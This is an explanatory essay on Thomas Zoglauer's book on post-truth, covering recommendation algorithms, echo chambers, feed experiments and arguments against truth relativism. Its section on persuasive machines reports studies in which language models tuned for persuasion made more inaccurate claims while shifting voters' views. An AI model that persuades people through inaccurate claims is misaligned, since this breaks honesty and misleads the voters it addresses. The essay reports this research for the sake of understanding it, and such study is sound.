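# Thomas Zoglauer on algorithms, social media and the manipulation of truth

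## Who is Thomas Zoglauer, and what has he written about truth online?

Thomas Zoglauer (born 1960) is a German philosopher of technology who teaches at the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus. His main work on truth and the internet is *Konstruierte Wahrheiten* ("Constructed Truths"), a short book first published in 2021. In it he explains how online media help produce conflicting accounts of the facts, and he argues that the existence of such accounts is no reason to think truth itself is relative.

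Zoglauer trained in mathematics, physics and philosophy at the University of Stuttgart, according to *Thomas Zoglauer*, an author page from frommann-holzboog, which published his early books. His 1991 dissertation dealt with the problem of theoretical terms, words such as "mass" or "force" for quantities that a physicist can measure only by relying on the theory in which the words occur. He criticised how one school, the structuralist theory of science, handled it. His 1997 habilitation (the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of a future professor) was on conflicts between norms, and on how far logic and reason can guide moral argument. He joined the university at Cottbus in 1993 and has lectured there in philosophy since 1998. Since 2006 he has been an *außerplanmäßiger Professor*, a professor without a chair, according to KrimDok's library entry *Zoglauer, Thomas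 1960-*, which also lists him as a grammar-school teacher of mathematics, physics and philosophy.

### The book

Zoglauer seems to have turned to online media late in his career. The publisher frommann-holzboog lists his fields as the philosophy of science, nature, technology and mind, and bioethics. The library network KOBV lists publications of his from 2009 to 2017, with titles on brain technology, human enhancement, robots and responsibility, and an introduction to formal logic. According to Gunnar Wolf's review *Constructed truths* (2024), the book was prompted by the events of 2020, when Covid-19 drove people into isolation and onto the internet. Throughout, the book uses Donald Trump as the example of a politician who took advantage of the confusion.

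*Constructed Truths* (Zoglauer, 2023), the English translation, appeared in February 2023 and has 149 pages. The machine translation service DeepL produced the text, and a human then revised it, mainly for content. The publisher warns that it will read differently from an ordinary translation. Quoting him closely requires care, because his key word, *postfaktisch*, becomes "post-truth" in the subtitle and "post-factual" in the publisher's description. A second German edition, *Konstruierte Wahrheiten* (Zoglauer, 2025), followed in June 2025. At 232 pages it is far longer than the translation, so he has probably added material, but the publisher's description and list of contents don't make clear what is new or whether he discusses generative AI.

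The book has four chapters. The first, *Phänomenologie des Postfaktischen* (2021), describes the post-factual as a phenomenon and appears to cover filter bubbles and echo chambers, conspiracy theories and fake news. Some contents lists have six headings, probably because they list these topics separately. The second chapter, *Epistemologie des Postfaktischen* (2021), covers the questions the post-factual raises about knowledge and how people justify their beliefs. The third is on theories of truth, including the correspondence theory, according to which a statement is true when it matches the world.

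The last chapter, on information and knowledge, has the most everyday examples in Wolf's summary. Does someone who looks up a fact online and carefully checks the source really own that knowledge? Can a person with no medical training diagnose an illness by honestly searching medical databases? Philosophers call what such a person has second-hand knowledge, which comes from other people, texts or search results rather than from one's own observation or proof.

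According to the publisher, "Constructed Truths" shows readers how to escape truth relativism, the view that a claim is true only relative to a person, group or framework. The title is easy to misread because it sounds like a defence of constructivism, the view that people and societies make knowledge or, in stronger versions, the facts themselves. The publisher also blames "post-factual thinking" for the present crisis. If that is a fair account of Zoglauer's position, it seems that better software could fix only part of the problem, because much of it lies in how people think. This conclusion about software is an inference from the blurb, which is weak evidence of a philosopher's considered view.

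Wolf reviewed the translation for *Computing Reviews* in March 2024. He had expected a book about how today's media bring about a post-truth mentality, and found that it turns to the nature of truth before the first chapter is over. He still enjoyed it, thought the style easy to follow despite the machine translation, and recommended the book to people who want to understand epistemology through its expressions in the modern world. His surprise is a little hard to explain, since the publisher's description includes the questions of what truth is and whether everything is socially constructed. He may have expected something else because Springer sells the translation as a computer science title, under "Computers and Society".

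Five days later, in the same journal, Anthony Duben (2024) praised the book even more warmly. He compared post-truth thinking to a virus that had escaped from a laboratory, with philosophy journals as the laboratory, and thought the book worth reading even for someone who reads one work of philosophy every ten years. Both men were writing for computing readers, and Wolf disputes none of the book's arguments. Their praise is good evidence that an outsider can follow Zoglauer, but weak evidence that other epistemologists would agree with him.

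He made a related argument in an essay for a volume he edited with Peter Klimczak, who teaches media, cultural and technical sciences at the same university, according to Lesehits' *Peter Klimczak*. The volume came out in German in 2021 and in English as Klimczak and Zoglauer (2023), *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*. Its premise is that software can filter out fakes only if someone has first worked out how fakes differ from facts, and facts from fictions. The book therefore combines conceptual and technical chapters. Axel Gelfert asks whether a scientific hoax can be a legitimate tool of inquiry, and Klimczak models fact, fiction and fake with set theory. Several of the later chapters describe programs that flag doubtful posts or trace where a news article got its information.

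Zoglauer's own chapter, "Truth Relativism, Science Skepticism and the Political Consequences", replies to Steve Fuller, a prominent figure in science and technology studies, the field that examines science as a social activity. In his book *Post-Truth*, as Zoglauer reads it, Fuller defends truth relativism, attacks the authority of experts and treats science as a game in which power decides what counts as true. Fuller also holds that people have long been living in a post-truth age. Zoglauer answers that relativism and scepticism about science help to bring about a post-truth society and may threaten democracy. He describes Trump as playing Fuller's game well. The chapter's first section has the same title as the first chapter of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*, so the two texts probably overlap. Its last section is on perspectival realism, the view that there is one reality independent of us,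 which we know only from particular standpoints.

### The vocabulary

Writers on this subject use a few important terms loosely, including *post-truth*, which describes a condition of public debate in which facts count for less than feeling, loyalty or rhetorical effect. The word caught on in 2016, when Oxford Dictionaries made it word of the year and the Society for the German Language did the same for *postfaktisch*. In a 2021 article for the Bavarian Academy of Sciences (BAdW), Christoph Neuberger recalls that facts suddenly seemed less certain in those years, and that the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran the headline "Zeit der Lügen" ("Time of Lies").

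In Wolf's summary of Zoglauer, "post-truth" has a stronger meaning, a state in which nobody can tell truth from falsehood any longer and rational discussion becomes impossible. A public can care too little about facts and still be able to find them out, so even many examples of carelessness do not establish this stronger claim.

Neuberger's article also gives survey figures that fit the stronger claim poorly. In the *Wissenschaftsbarometer*, a German opinion survey about science, the share of respondents who said they trusted science completely rose from 9 per cent in November 2019 to 36 per cent in April 2020, early in the pandemic. People who had lost all sense of what is true and false would hardly have turned to scientists in such numbers. But the second figure comes from an emergency and doesn't show how long the trust lasted.

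*Fake news* here means false or misleading claims presented as news. Roman Hummel points out, in a chapter of *Elektronische Medien im "postfaktischen" Zeitalter*, edited by Berka, Holoubek and Leitl-Staudinger, that the phrase literally means a false report that someone spreads in public. Other writers also require intent. Hyvönen (2021), in *Review of Alison MacKenzie, Jennifer Rose, and Ibrar Bhatt (Eds.)*, defines fake news as deliberate mis- and disinformation, and insists that in this sense it has a long history, even if people now associate it with Trump and Brexit. If a father forwards an article about a false cure because he believes it, he has spread fake news in the broad sense, but on Hyvönen's definition the article is fake news only if someone who wrote or shared it before him meant to deceive.

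Trump used the phrase in yet another way. Hummel recounts that Trump told journalists "you are fake news" shortly before taking office in January 2017. Days later, his adviser Kellyanne Conway defended a verifiably false claim about the size of his inauguration crowd as "alternative facts". A politician who uses the phrase this way tells listeners whom to disbelieve without having to dispute any particular report.

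A *filter bubble* is a narrowed supply of information produced by personalised selection, often without the user noticing. The American internet activist Eli Pariser made the term popular with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A search engine or social network records what each person clicks on, estimates what they will want next, and puts that at the top. In Pariser's best-known example, he asked two friends to search for "BP" in the spring of 2010, while oil from the company's well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. One friend got news, and the other got information for investors.

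An example with only two people cannot show how common such differences are or how much they matter, but it does illustrate what worried Pariser. His friends had not chosen which search results they got and could not see what the search engine had left out, whereas someone who buys a partisan newspaper has chosen it and knows roughly which way it leans.

An *echo chamber* is a community whose members reinforce one another's beliefs and distrust outside sources. People often use the term interchangeably with "filter bubble". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects to this kind of conflation in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In what he calls an epistemic bubble, people do not hear relevant outside voices, perhaps without anyone intending it. In an echo chamber, they may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. A filter bubble in Pariser's sense is an epistemic bubble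 produced by a personalising program. People can also create an epistemic bubble without such a program, by choosing friends who think as they do.

A student might be in an epistemic bubble because her friends all vote the same way and post the same articles, so she has never come across a good argument for the other side. If a cousin sends her one, she may well read it and think again. Nguyen's own example of an echo chamber, which draws on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh told his listeners what the mainstream press was reporting and warned them that the press was malicious and would attack him. When a critical article then appeared, a loyal listener could count it as a successful prediction and trust Limbaugh more, so exposure to the other side can make an echo chamber stronger.

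Zoglauer's table of contents puts filter bubbles and echo chambers under a single heading. A program that ranks posts by expected clicks could easily explain why someone never encounters the other side. It is less obvious how such a program would make anyone distrust people on that side, and Rush Limbaugh fostered that distrust in his listeners by radio.

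## How does he think algorithms and social media divide people over facts, and is he right?

Zoglauer's first chapter describes how the internet freed people from editors, and how personalised news then sorted them into groups that disagree about basic facts. Recent experiments support part of this account. Recommendation algorithms clearly change what people see, and an experiment on X found that the way a feed ranks posts can make people more or less hostile towards political opponents. There is much less evidence that feeds change people's factual beliefs, the claim on which Zoglauer's account most depends.

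### The steps in his account

Gunnar Wolf's review, *Constructed truths*, summarizes the chapter in order in one long paragraph, so where he writes that one thing "led to" another, the causal claim may be partly his own. He also doesn't report how Zoglauer divides the blame among algorithms, users and politicians, so assigning a cause to each step takes some guesswork.

Zoglauer's account begins with people communicating online without editors, which gave users new power and for a while looked like a utopia. Newspaper editors could no longer keep embarrassing stories from the public or stop false ones. At this stage, the problem came from users taking advantage of cheap publishing, not from algorithms.

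Recommendation algorithms, or "algorithmic gatekeepers", then took over the editor's job of deciding which news reaches whom. They gave users news that matched the interests they had already shown, so each user got a differently distorted picture. The algorithm is the main cause here, although it works from the user's own clicks. Newspaper editors also select news, but all of a paper's readers get the same selection and can argue about it with one another.

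According to Wolf, personalised news increased polarisation, and communities formed around particular ways of framing events. These communities became echo chambers with separate pictures of reality. Users play a larger part at this step, because a program can recommend a group but users have to join it and post in it.

Conspiracy theories came next and, "necessarily", in Wolf's word, so did the science denial and pseudoscience that peaked during Covid-19. "Necessarily" is too strong, because many like-minded groups online, such as those for gardeners, never come to deny science. Somebody also has to invent a conspiracy theory before a group can spread it, and the pandemic itself had frightened many people.

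At the next step, readers decide on purely subjective grounds whether global warming is real or propaganda, and they doubt what traditional news outlets present as fact. Wolf calls this "fake news", an odd use of the term, because here it describes how people read rather than what anyone publishes. If the description is right, users are mostly the cause at this step.

The last step is post-truth, in which claims serve only a rhetorical purpose. Political actors matter most here. In the abstract of his chapter in *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*, Zoglauer writes that Donald Trump knows how to pass off his personal opinion as definite truth. A politician can do that at a rally or on television, without a personalised feed.

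Eric Veiga Andriolo criticised accounts of this kind in 2020, a year before Zoglauer's book came out. He analysed writing on post-truth in Portuguese and English and repeatedly found the claim that platform algorithms bring like-minded people together and trigger irrational tendencies they already have. Andriolo thought this claim got people's online behaviour wrong. Zoglauer's account, at least in Wolf's summary, is similar enough to face the same objection.

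### How a feed can drift

A made-up example, not Zoglauer's, shows how personalisation could narrow what someone sees. Suppose a feed contains 100 posts, half from side A and half from side B. A user who mildly prefers A clicks on 60% of the A posts and 40% of the B posts, or 30 A posts and 20 B posts. The program fills the next feed in proportion to those clicks, so 60% of it comes from A. With the same habits, the user now clicks on 36 A posts and 16 B posts, so the third feed is 69% A, and the fourth, by the same process, is 77% A.

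If A's share of one feed is *a*, its share of the next is 0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*)). Each round multiplies the ratio of A posts to B posts by 1.5. After ten rounds the feed is 98% A, although the user's taste has not changed.

The user and the program are both responsible for this. If the feed had stayed half and half, 60% of the posts the user opened would have come from A. By the fourth feed about 84% do, and the program accounts for the difference. The program's design also matters a good deal. If it counted every click since the beginning, instead of only those on the latest feed, A's share of the feed would rise more slowly, from 50% to 60%, 65% and then 68%.

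The model leaves out most of what happens on a real platform. Real feeds also include advertisements, posts from friends and posts the program is testing, and users get bored, watch television and talk to colleagues. They also click on posts that infuriate them, so a program designed to maximize clicks might show them more posts from the other side, probably the worst ones.

The arithmetic also has nothing to do with truth, since A and B could be two football clubs. To explain how a narrow feed leads to false beliefs, we also need to explain why people believe and pass on what they see.

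### An explanation without filter bubbles

In *Schlechte Nachrichten* ("Bad News"), Romy Jaster and David Lanius explain why echo chambers form easily on social media mostly in terms of psychology and money. They think the theory of filter bubbles isn't needed to explain this, and they consider Eli Pariser's claims about such bubbles disputed and poorly supported.

They start from the fact that there is more information online than anyone can take in. Attention is therefore scarce, and whoever attracts it can sell it to advertisers or turn it into political influence. Simple, unusual, negative or familiar reports attract the most attention. Journalists who check their facts can supply such reports only to a limited extent, whereas someone who makes things up can fit a story to the audience exactly.

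*Auswirkungen Systemischer Risiken* (2025), a report from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, gives a similar explanation. It lists recommendation algorithms that favour polarising posts among the ways disinformation spreads, along with coordinated fake accounts, manipulation of search engines and generative AI.

Jaster and Lanius also argue that people usually scroll quickly and intuitively, which is when biases have most effect. People find evidence against their beliefs unpleasant, so they look for confirmation and for others who agree with them. So many people are online that almost any claim will seem credible to someone. Jaster and Lanius call the resulting groups echo chambers, but they mean only that members don't encounter opposing views. That is closer to what C. Thi Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble.

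Within such a group, a false story can spread through an *information cascade*, in which people believe a claim because others do, though nobody has independent grounds for it. Jaster and Lanius stress that this can happen even when everyone behaves rationally.

Suppose members of a group decide one after another whether to believe a rumour. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and each can see what the earlier members decided but not their hints. If the first two both believe the rumour, the third should believe it too, even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so later decisions reveal no further hints. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

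The first two hints are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine, so one group in five ends up in a cascade towards the wrong answer. A member who relied on her own hint alone would be wrong one time in three, so it is sensible for her to follow the others. But if a large group pooled all its hints, it would almost always get the right answer. The cascade in this example happens without a recommendation algorithm, because members can see one another's opinions, as people can when a platform displays likes and shares.

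Jaster and Lanius also describe *conformity cascades*, in which people go along with the group in public without changing their minds. Someone who doubts a story may share it anyway because she would lose friends if she disagreed. In polarised groups, people can share a post to show that they belong. So we can't tell from the number of shares how many people believe a story. This is a problem for Zoglauer's account, or at least for Wolf's version of it, because two groups that post contradictory claims may disagree about the facts less than they appear to.

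Jaster and Lanius also give politicians and other deliberate deceivers a larger role. They count a report as fake news only if it is false or misleading and its author either means to deceive or doesn't care about the truth. They say most such reports start in niche forums and on special websites, move to social media, and reach traditional media and politics once they have spread far enough. Political actors can use them to deceive the public, strengthen a group's identity, demonstrate power or destabilise the political order. Of these aims, only deceiving the public clearly requires many people to believe the story.

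### What the experiments found

The largest tests of these ideas took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published the first results in 2023. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

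The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw, and they spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, as Zoglauer's account would predict. But they also saw more from untrustworthy sources, so the usual algorithm had been filtering out some of that material. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in hostility towards the other party, in opinions on issues or in political knowledge.

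Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea of echo chambers more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They found that about half of what a typical American user saw on Facebook came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, although little of it was political news. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they then cut like-minded content by about a third. The change exposed people to more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but it had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including hostility, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

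A third experiment from the project comes closest to testing cascades, which depend on sharing. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw far less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They became no less polarised and knew less about the news. Resharing spreads true reports as well as false ones, and in this case people seem to have lost more by missing the true ones than they gained by missing the false ones.

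These results count against a simple version of Zoglauer's account, but they don't refute it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, so the "usual" feed in the comparison had stricter safeguards than normal. The participants had been using these platforms for years, and their friends and politicians mostly kept using the ordinary feeds. Zoglauer describes a change in public life over decades, and changing some people's feeds for three months can't show what the country would be like if those feeds had never existed.

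Later experiments on X found effects that the Facebook studies had not. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that could reorder feeds without the platform's cooperation. It used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X with the extension. Participants who saw fewer such posts felt warmer toward the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about as much.

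Two points is a small shift, though the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the United States. The experiment ran for only ten days, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last or grow. Its main result also concerns feelings, and people can dislike each other more without disagreeing more about the facts.

Nyhan and colleagues changed which side the posts came from and found no effect on hostility, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed how hostile the posts were and found one. This suggests that the tone of a feed may matter more than its political balance, though the studies also differed in platform and year. That would fit the view of the media researcher Axel Bruns, who argues in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* that people who worry about echo chambers and filter bubbles are focusing on the wrong problem. As his title suggests, he thinks the trouble comes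 from people being too connected, not too isolated.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) gives Zoglauer the most experimental support. In 2023 the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions, becoming, for example, about five percentage points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was turned off.

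This may explain why the Facebook experiments found so little. Turning off an algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects, so an experiment that only turns it off could miss them. But the result doesn't quite fit a theory of filter bubbles, which predicts that users will drift towards whichever of A or B they already prefer, as they do in the made-up feed. On X, the average user drifted to the right, and hostility between the parties did not change significantly. It is also unclear whether anyone changed their mind about a fact, because whether an investigation is acceptable is partly a question of values.

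Research on whether echo chambers exist is just as divided. David Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (2025) and found that the answer depends heavily on the method. Researchers who map who is connected to whom online often find echo chambers. Those who use surveys, or look at everything people read and watch, tend not to. Both could be right, since someone may repost only his own side on X and still watch the evening news. Many of the studies are about the United States, whose two-party system makes it easy to sort people into two camps, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about Germany.

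### Bots and persuasive machines

Neither Wolf's review nor the contents list of Zoglauer's second edition mentions social bots or machine-generated text. Jaster and Lanius do discuss bots, and their theory of cascades suggests an obvious use for them. If a thousand automated accounts like a post, it looks as though a thousand people believe it. This makes the claim more credible to some readers and makes others more reluctant to question it. Jaster and Lanius add that researchers disagree about how much influence bots have.

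Unlike bots of that kind, which only need to press a button, AI systems can now argue with people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

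These findings don't fully fit Zoglauer's account, in which personalisation is what leads people astray. In the experiment, a machine could change people's minds with much the same arguments for everyone, and without hiding the other side from them. The experiment had an advantage over real life, since participants had agreed to a conversation that most people would scroll past. But the models tested are already old, and current ones may well be more persuasive.

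In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with AI models shifted voters' support for candidates during real election campaigns. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

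AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had a language model talk with 2,190 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. At least some people who believe conspiracy theories will listen to contrary evidence when it addresses their particular reasons.

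## Why does he deny that everyone has their own truth?

Zoglauer accepts that people online come to believe different things about the facts, but he denies that this makes different things true for different people. He can defend this position without claiming that anyone sees the world from a neutral standpoint. His argument is weaker when he blames relativist thinking for the state of politics, because a politician can lie without having a theory of truth.

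### From different beliefs to different truths

In his review, *Constructed truths*, Gunnar Wolf writes that online "truth seems to become a group belief". Zoglauer raises a similar worry in the front pages of his book, in a passage quoted in *What is Truth?*, a chapter from an eCampusOntario course on propaganda. He asks whether there are alternative conceptions of reality if there are no objective facts and truth is always relative to a perspective. He adds that people who think truth is relative and socially constructed "cannot complain" when Trump takes a different view of the truth.

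A made-up example, not Zoglauer's, shows why believing a claim doesn't make it true. Two Facebook groups in one town, Save Our Pool and Town News, disagree about whether the council sold the swimming pool in May. Members of Save Our Pool have seen a photograph of a signed contract, and a neighbour who works at the town hall says it looks genuine. Members of Town News have read the council's denial. In fact somebody forged the contract, and the council did not sell the pool.

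The groups have different beliefs, each with fairly good justification. A photograph and a well-placed neighbour are decent evidence, and councils sometimes issue false denials. But "The council sold the pool in May" was false even when Save Our Pool had good reason to believe it. A resident who believed there had been no sale because of a coin toss would have had a true belief with no justification.

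When the forgery comes out, members of Save Our Pool will say they were wrong to believe that the council had sold the pool, not that this was true for them until Thursday.

"True for them" is harmless as shorthand for "they believe it", but a group's belief doesn't make a claim true. If it did, two groups making opposite claims wouldn't be disagreeing. Each would be reporting its own truth, and both could be right, like two people who each say "I'm hungry". The philosopher Lutz Wingert makes the general point in *Anti-Relativismus ohne Dogmatismus* that whether a statement meets its truth conditions does not depend on who makes it.

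### Fuller's defence of post-truth

Steve Fuller, whom Zoglauer chose as his opponent, set out his position in a 2021 reply to William Lynch, a historian and former student of Fuller's. He starts from the *symmetry principle*, which David Bloor introduced into the sociology of science in 1976. A researcher who follows it describes each party to a dispute from that party's own standpoint, then investigates how they clash. Many sociologists treat this as a method for studying scientists. Fuller extends it to everyone and concludes that "all perspectives are in principle equal". In his view, any perspective could supply the language in which people settle what the others are talking about, and which one does so depends on who controls the "rules of the game".

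He illustrates this with a translation manual for the post-truth condition, in which my democracy is your populism, my expert consensus is your groupthink, and my common sense is your filter bubble.

Fuller sees this as an extension of democracy. Many people outside the scientific establishment are better educated than ever, including in science, but they have no standing in it without an academic post. He also points out that people who lose scientific disputes can regain influence later. Max Planck vilified Ernst Mach, but Mach's critical history of mechanics still inspired Einstein and Heisenberg.

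Fuller is not quite the truth relativist that Zoglauer describes in *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*. Fuller rejects ordinary relativism, which he associates with isolated cultures that each have their own worldview. He calls his alternative constructivism, or "reflexive relativism", and says that any dominant perspective must at some point prove itself against its competitors. Zoglauer's label is still fair if the rules for proving a perspective are also open to dispute, as Fuller often seems to think.

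Zoglauer could use the translation manual against Fuller. Fuller says that X and Y are the same thing under two descriptions, just as the Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus. If so, both sides are talking about the same thing. Two people who describe the same council meeting as "deliberation" and "obfuscation" disagree about its worth, but either could be mistaken about who attended. The manual is useful for exposing loaded words, but not for settling factual questions such as whether the council sold a pool.

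### Experts and sceptics

Zoglauer's essay then discusses Fuller, who calls his position "anti-expertise". Fuller argues that everyone belongs to several groups at once, so it is hard to say where any one group's authority over knowledge begins and ends. He also criticizes "academic rentiership", by which he means practices that restrict the flow of knowledge, such as requiring a degree before society will treat someone with respect.

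Lynch (2022) answers him in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?* Lynch agrees that all knowledge grows out of social practice, and he thinks science could be better organised. But he argues that strict symmetry treats experts as either always right or always wrong, which leaves no room to ask whether a particular expert is right about a particular thing. Lynch also doubts that experts are in charge, since powerful people use them without necessarily sharing their beliefs or goals.

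His most useful example concerns AIDS activists, who attacked the strict protocols for testing drugs. Although they were outsiders, they reopened the debate and got experts to change the protocols. But winning the argument couldn't make a drug work, and the activists later gave up their own looser approach because it had failed to find effective treatments quickly.

Scepticism about science, the essay's next topic, is easy to confuse with relativism. A sceptic doubts that scientists have found the truth but still thinks there is one, whereas a relativist thinks there is no truth beyond what each framework contains. Mach's story shows that a scientific establishment can be wrong, which supports modest scepticism but not relativism.

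Conspiracy theorists are rarely relativists either. Someone who believes that vaccines contain microchips thinks this is plainly true and that officials are hiding it. Lynch similarly observes that during the pandemic people accused the health authorities of malice as well as error. Zoglauer blames both relativism and scepticism, but an argument against relativism won't change the mind of someone who believes in the microchips.

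### Agreement and correspondence

According to the crudest *consensus theory*, a claim is true if a community accepts it. The main problem is that a community could then never be wrong about anything it agreed on. Save Our Pool would have been right about the sale until its members changed their minds, and people who once agreed that the sun circles the earth would have been right too.

More careful versions appeal to the agreement that inquirers would reach if they had unlimited time and evidence. Fuller mentions Charles Sanders Peirce among the philosophers who placed scientific truth in the indefinite future in this way. This allows for mistakes, but some facts leave no trace. A definite number of people were in the pool at noon on some day in 1974, and perhaps no inquiry, however long, could recover that number. These versions also need to explain why ideal inquirers would agree. The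 obvious explanation is that the evidence would lead them to what actually happened, but this already relies on a fact independent of their agreement.

On the *correspondence theory*, "The council sold the pool" is true if and only if the council sold the pool. The usual objection is that people can't compare a sentence directly with the world, only with documents, observations and other beliefs. *Rechtfertigung epistemischer Kriterien*, a German chapter on how to justify standards of knowledge, treats correspondence as one of the points that divide absolutists from anti-absolutists. Absolutists assume that the content of scientific statements corresponds to how the world is, while anti-absolutists deny at least that anyone can justify this assumption by logic.

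This is a serious objection to anyone who claims certainty. It is a weaker objection to the correspondence theory, because it concerns how we find out what is true rather than what truth is. A thermometer may be the only way to learn the temperature of a sealed tank, but the reading isn't the temperature. The theory has more trouble with mathematics and ethics, where it is hard to say what part of the world a true statement matches. Zoglauer can leave that problem open because his criticism of post-factual politics is mostly about ordinary facts.

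### Can a framework decide what exists?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists typically insist that if something is only relatively so, there is no vantage point outside all frameworks from which to settle it. A relativist would therefore object to the swimming-pool example, because the reader is simply told, as if from such a vantage point, that the council sold nothing. Nobody in the town has that vantage point, but the residents don't need it to disagree. When they look up the land register, they assume that there is something to find out and that it might not be what they expect.

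The encyclopedia also reports two common charges against relativism, that it is incoherent and that it is intellectually permissive. The charge of incoherence usually begins by applying relativism to itself. If the claim that every truth is relative to a framework is true in every framework, it is an exception to itself. If it is true only in the relativist's framework, Zoglauer can keep his own, where it is false. A relativist can choose the second option without contradicting herself, but she then has no reason to offer him for adopting her framework.

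A related argument concerns claims such as "The sale is real for Save Our Pool". If that claim is true for everyone, then at least one fact, about what Save Our Pool accepts, is not relative to a group. If it is true only for some further group, we can ask whether its being true for that group is itself true for everyone, and so on without end.

Zoglauer's remark that relativists "cannot complain" about Trump is part of the charge of permissiveness, and it goes a little too far. A relativist can say that Trump's claims are false in her own framework, and vote against him. If he doesn't believe what he says, she can also call him a liar, because his claims aren't true even "for him". But she can't say that he is mistaken by a standard that applies to him whether he accepts it or not. This is a real loss, but it doesn't prove relativism false, since a true theory can have unwelcome consequences.

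Zoglauer next criticises ontological relativism, the view that what exists, and not only what counts as true, depends on a framework. Constructivism about facts is similar, but emphasises that people make the facts. Fuller says he began by thinking of reality as what the mind makes by transforming whatever lies outside it, and of "matter" as whatever resists. Even that version includes something people did not make, because otherwise nothing could resist them.

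In *Angst vor der Wahrheit*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian examines three versions of the claim that knowledge is merely a social construction and truth merely relative. He rejects all three and concludes that the world is as it is, independently of us. The main difficulty for stronger versions of the claim is explaining facts about the time before people existed. Dinosaurs lived long before anyone had a concept of them, so it is hard to see how people could have made it a fact that dinosaurs existed.

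People do construct some things, including constellations, money and ownership. A culture that groups the stars differently will have no Great Bear, but the stars will be in the same places. Whether the swimming pool was sold is a harder case, because sales exist only where people have property laws. But a fact can depend on society as a whole without depending on what any one group believes about it. Given those laws, a Facebook group can still be wrong about whether the council signed a contract.

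### Elections

The essay's section on post-factual politics applies the dispute to democracy. Fuller thinks a healthy democracy tolerates sudden reversals, which he calls "quantum moments", such as Brexit and Trump's victory in 2016. The United States reversed course again in 2020, and he concludes that American democracy is very healthy, even if the results "don't look very pretty".

Lynch finds this politically tone-deaf. He argues that the people who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 were ready to suspend democracy if voters chose the wrong candidate, and refused to consider any evidence against their story of a stolen election. He also thinks Fuller exaggerates how open the contest is online. Fuller wants the rules of the game to be open to dispute, but a few large companies have already written those rules into the code of their platforms.

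Fuller faces a further problem, which gives Zoglauer probably his best argument that relativism may threaten democracy. Fuller values elections because they let losers return to power. But an election can transfer power only if both parties accept that there is a correct vote count, which neither controls. If each party had its own true total, a losing incumbent would have no reason to leave office. Elections therefore depend on at least one fact that isn't relative to the parties.

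### Many standpoints, one world

Zoglauer's last two sections concern the limits of relativism and perspectival realism. Some things are clearly relative. Whether it is rude to eat with your hands depends on where you are, and whether olives taste good depends on who is eating them. Relativity in physics is a more interesting case, and it matters here because Fuller models his symmetry principle on Einstein.

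Suppose a lamp on a spaceship flashes twice, four seconds apart by the ship's clock, while the ship passes the Earth at 60% of the speed of light. The crew see both flashes at the same place on board. Observers on Earth measure five seconds and three light-seconds between the flashes. Time and distance are relative to the observer, but both groups get the same answer if they square the time in seconds and subtract the square of the distance in light-seconds: 4² − 0² = 16 for the crew, and 5² − 3² = 16 for the observers on Earth. Einstein's equations also determine what each group should measure, so an observer on Earth who reports four seconds has made a mistake.

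Perspectival realism holds that there is one reality and many standpoints, so a claim can still be false. A swimming pool illustrates this, though the example is not Zoglauer's. An architect may say that the pool is 25 metres long, an accountant that it loses money, and a swimmer that the water is too cold in April. All three may be right, because their claims don't contradict each other. But if the council did not sell the pool in May, the claim that it did is false from every standpoint, including that of the person making it.

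Kathleen Higgins, in *Nietzsche was not a relativist*, finds a similar combination in Nietzsche, who is often accused of abolishing truth. On her reading, he thought that people cannot escape their human perspective, and he wanted them to test their interpretations against the evidence and against one another.

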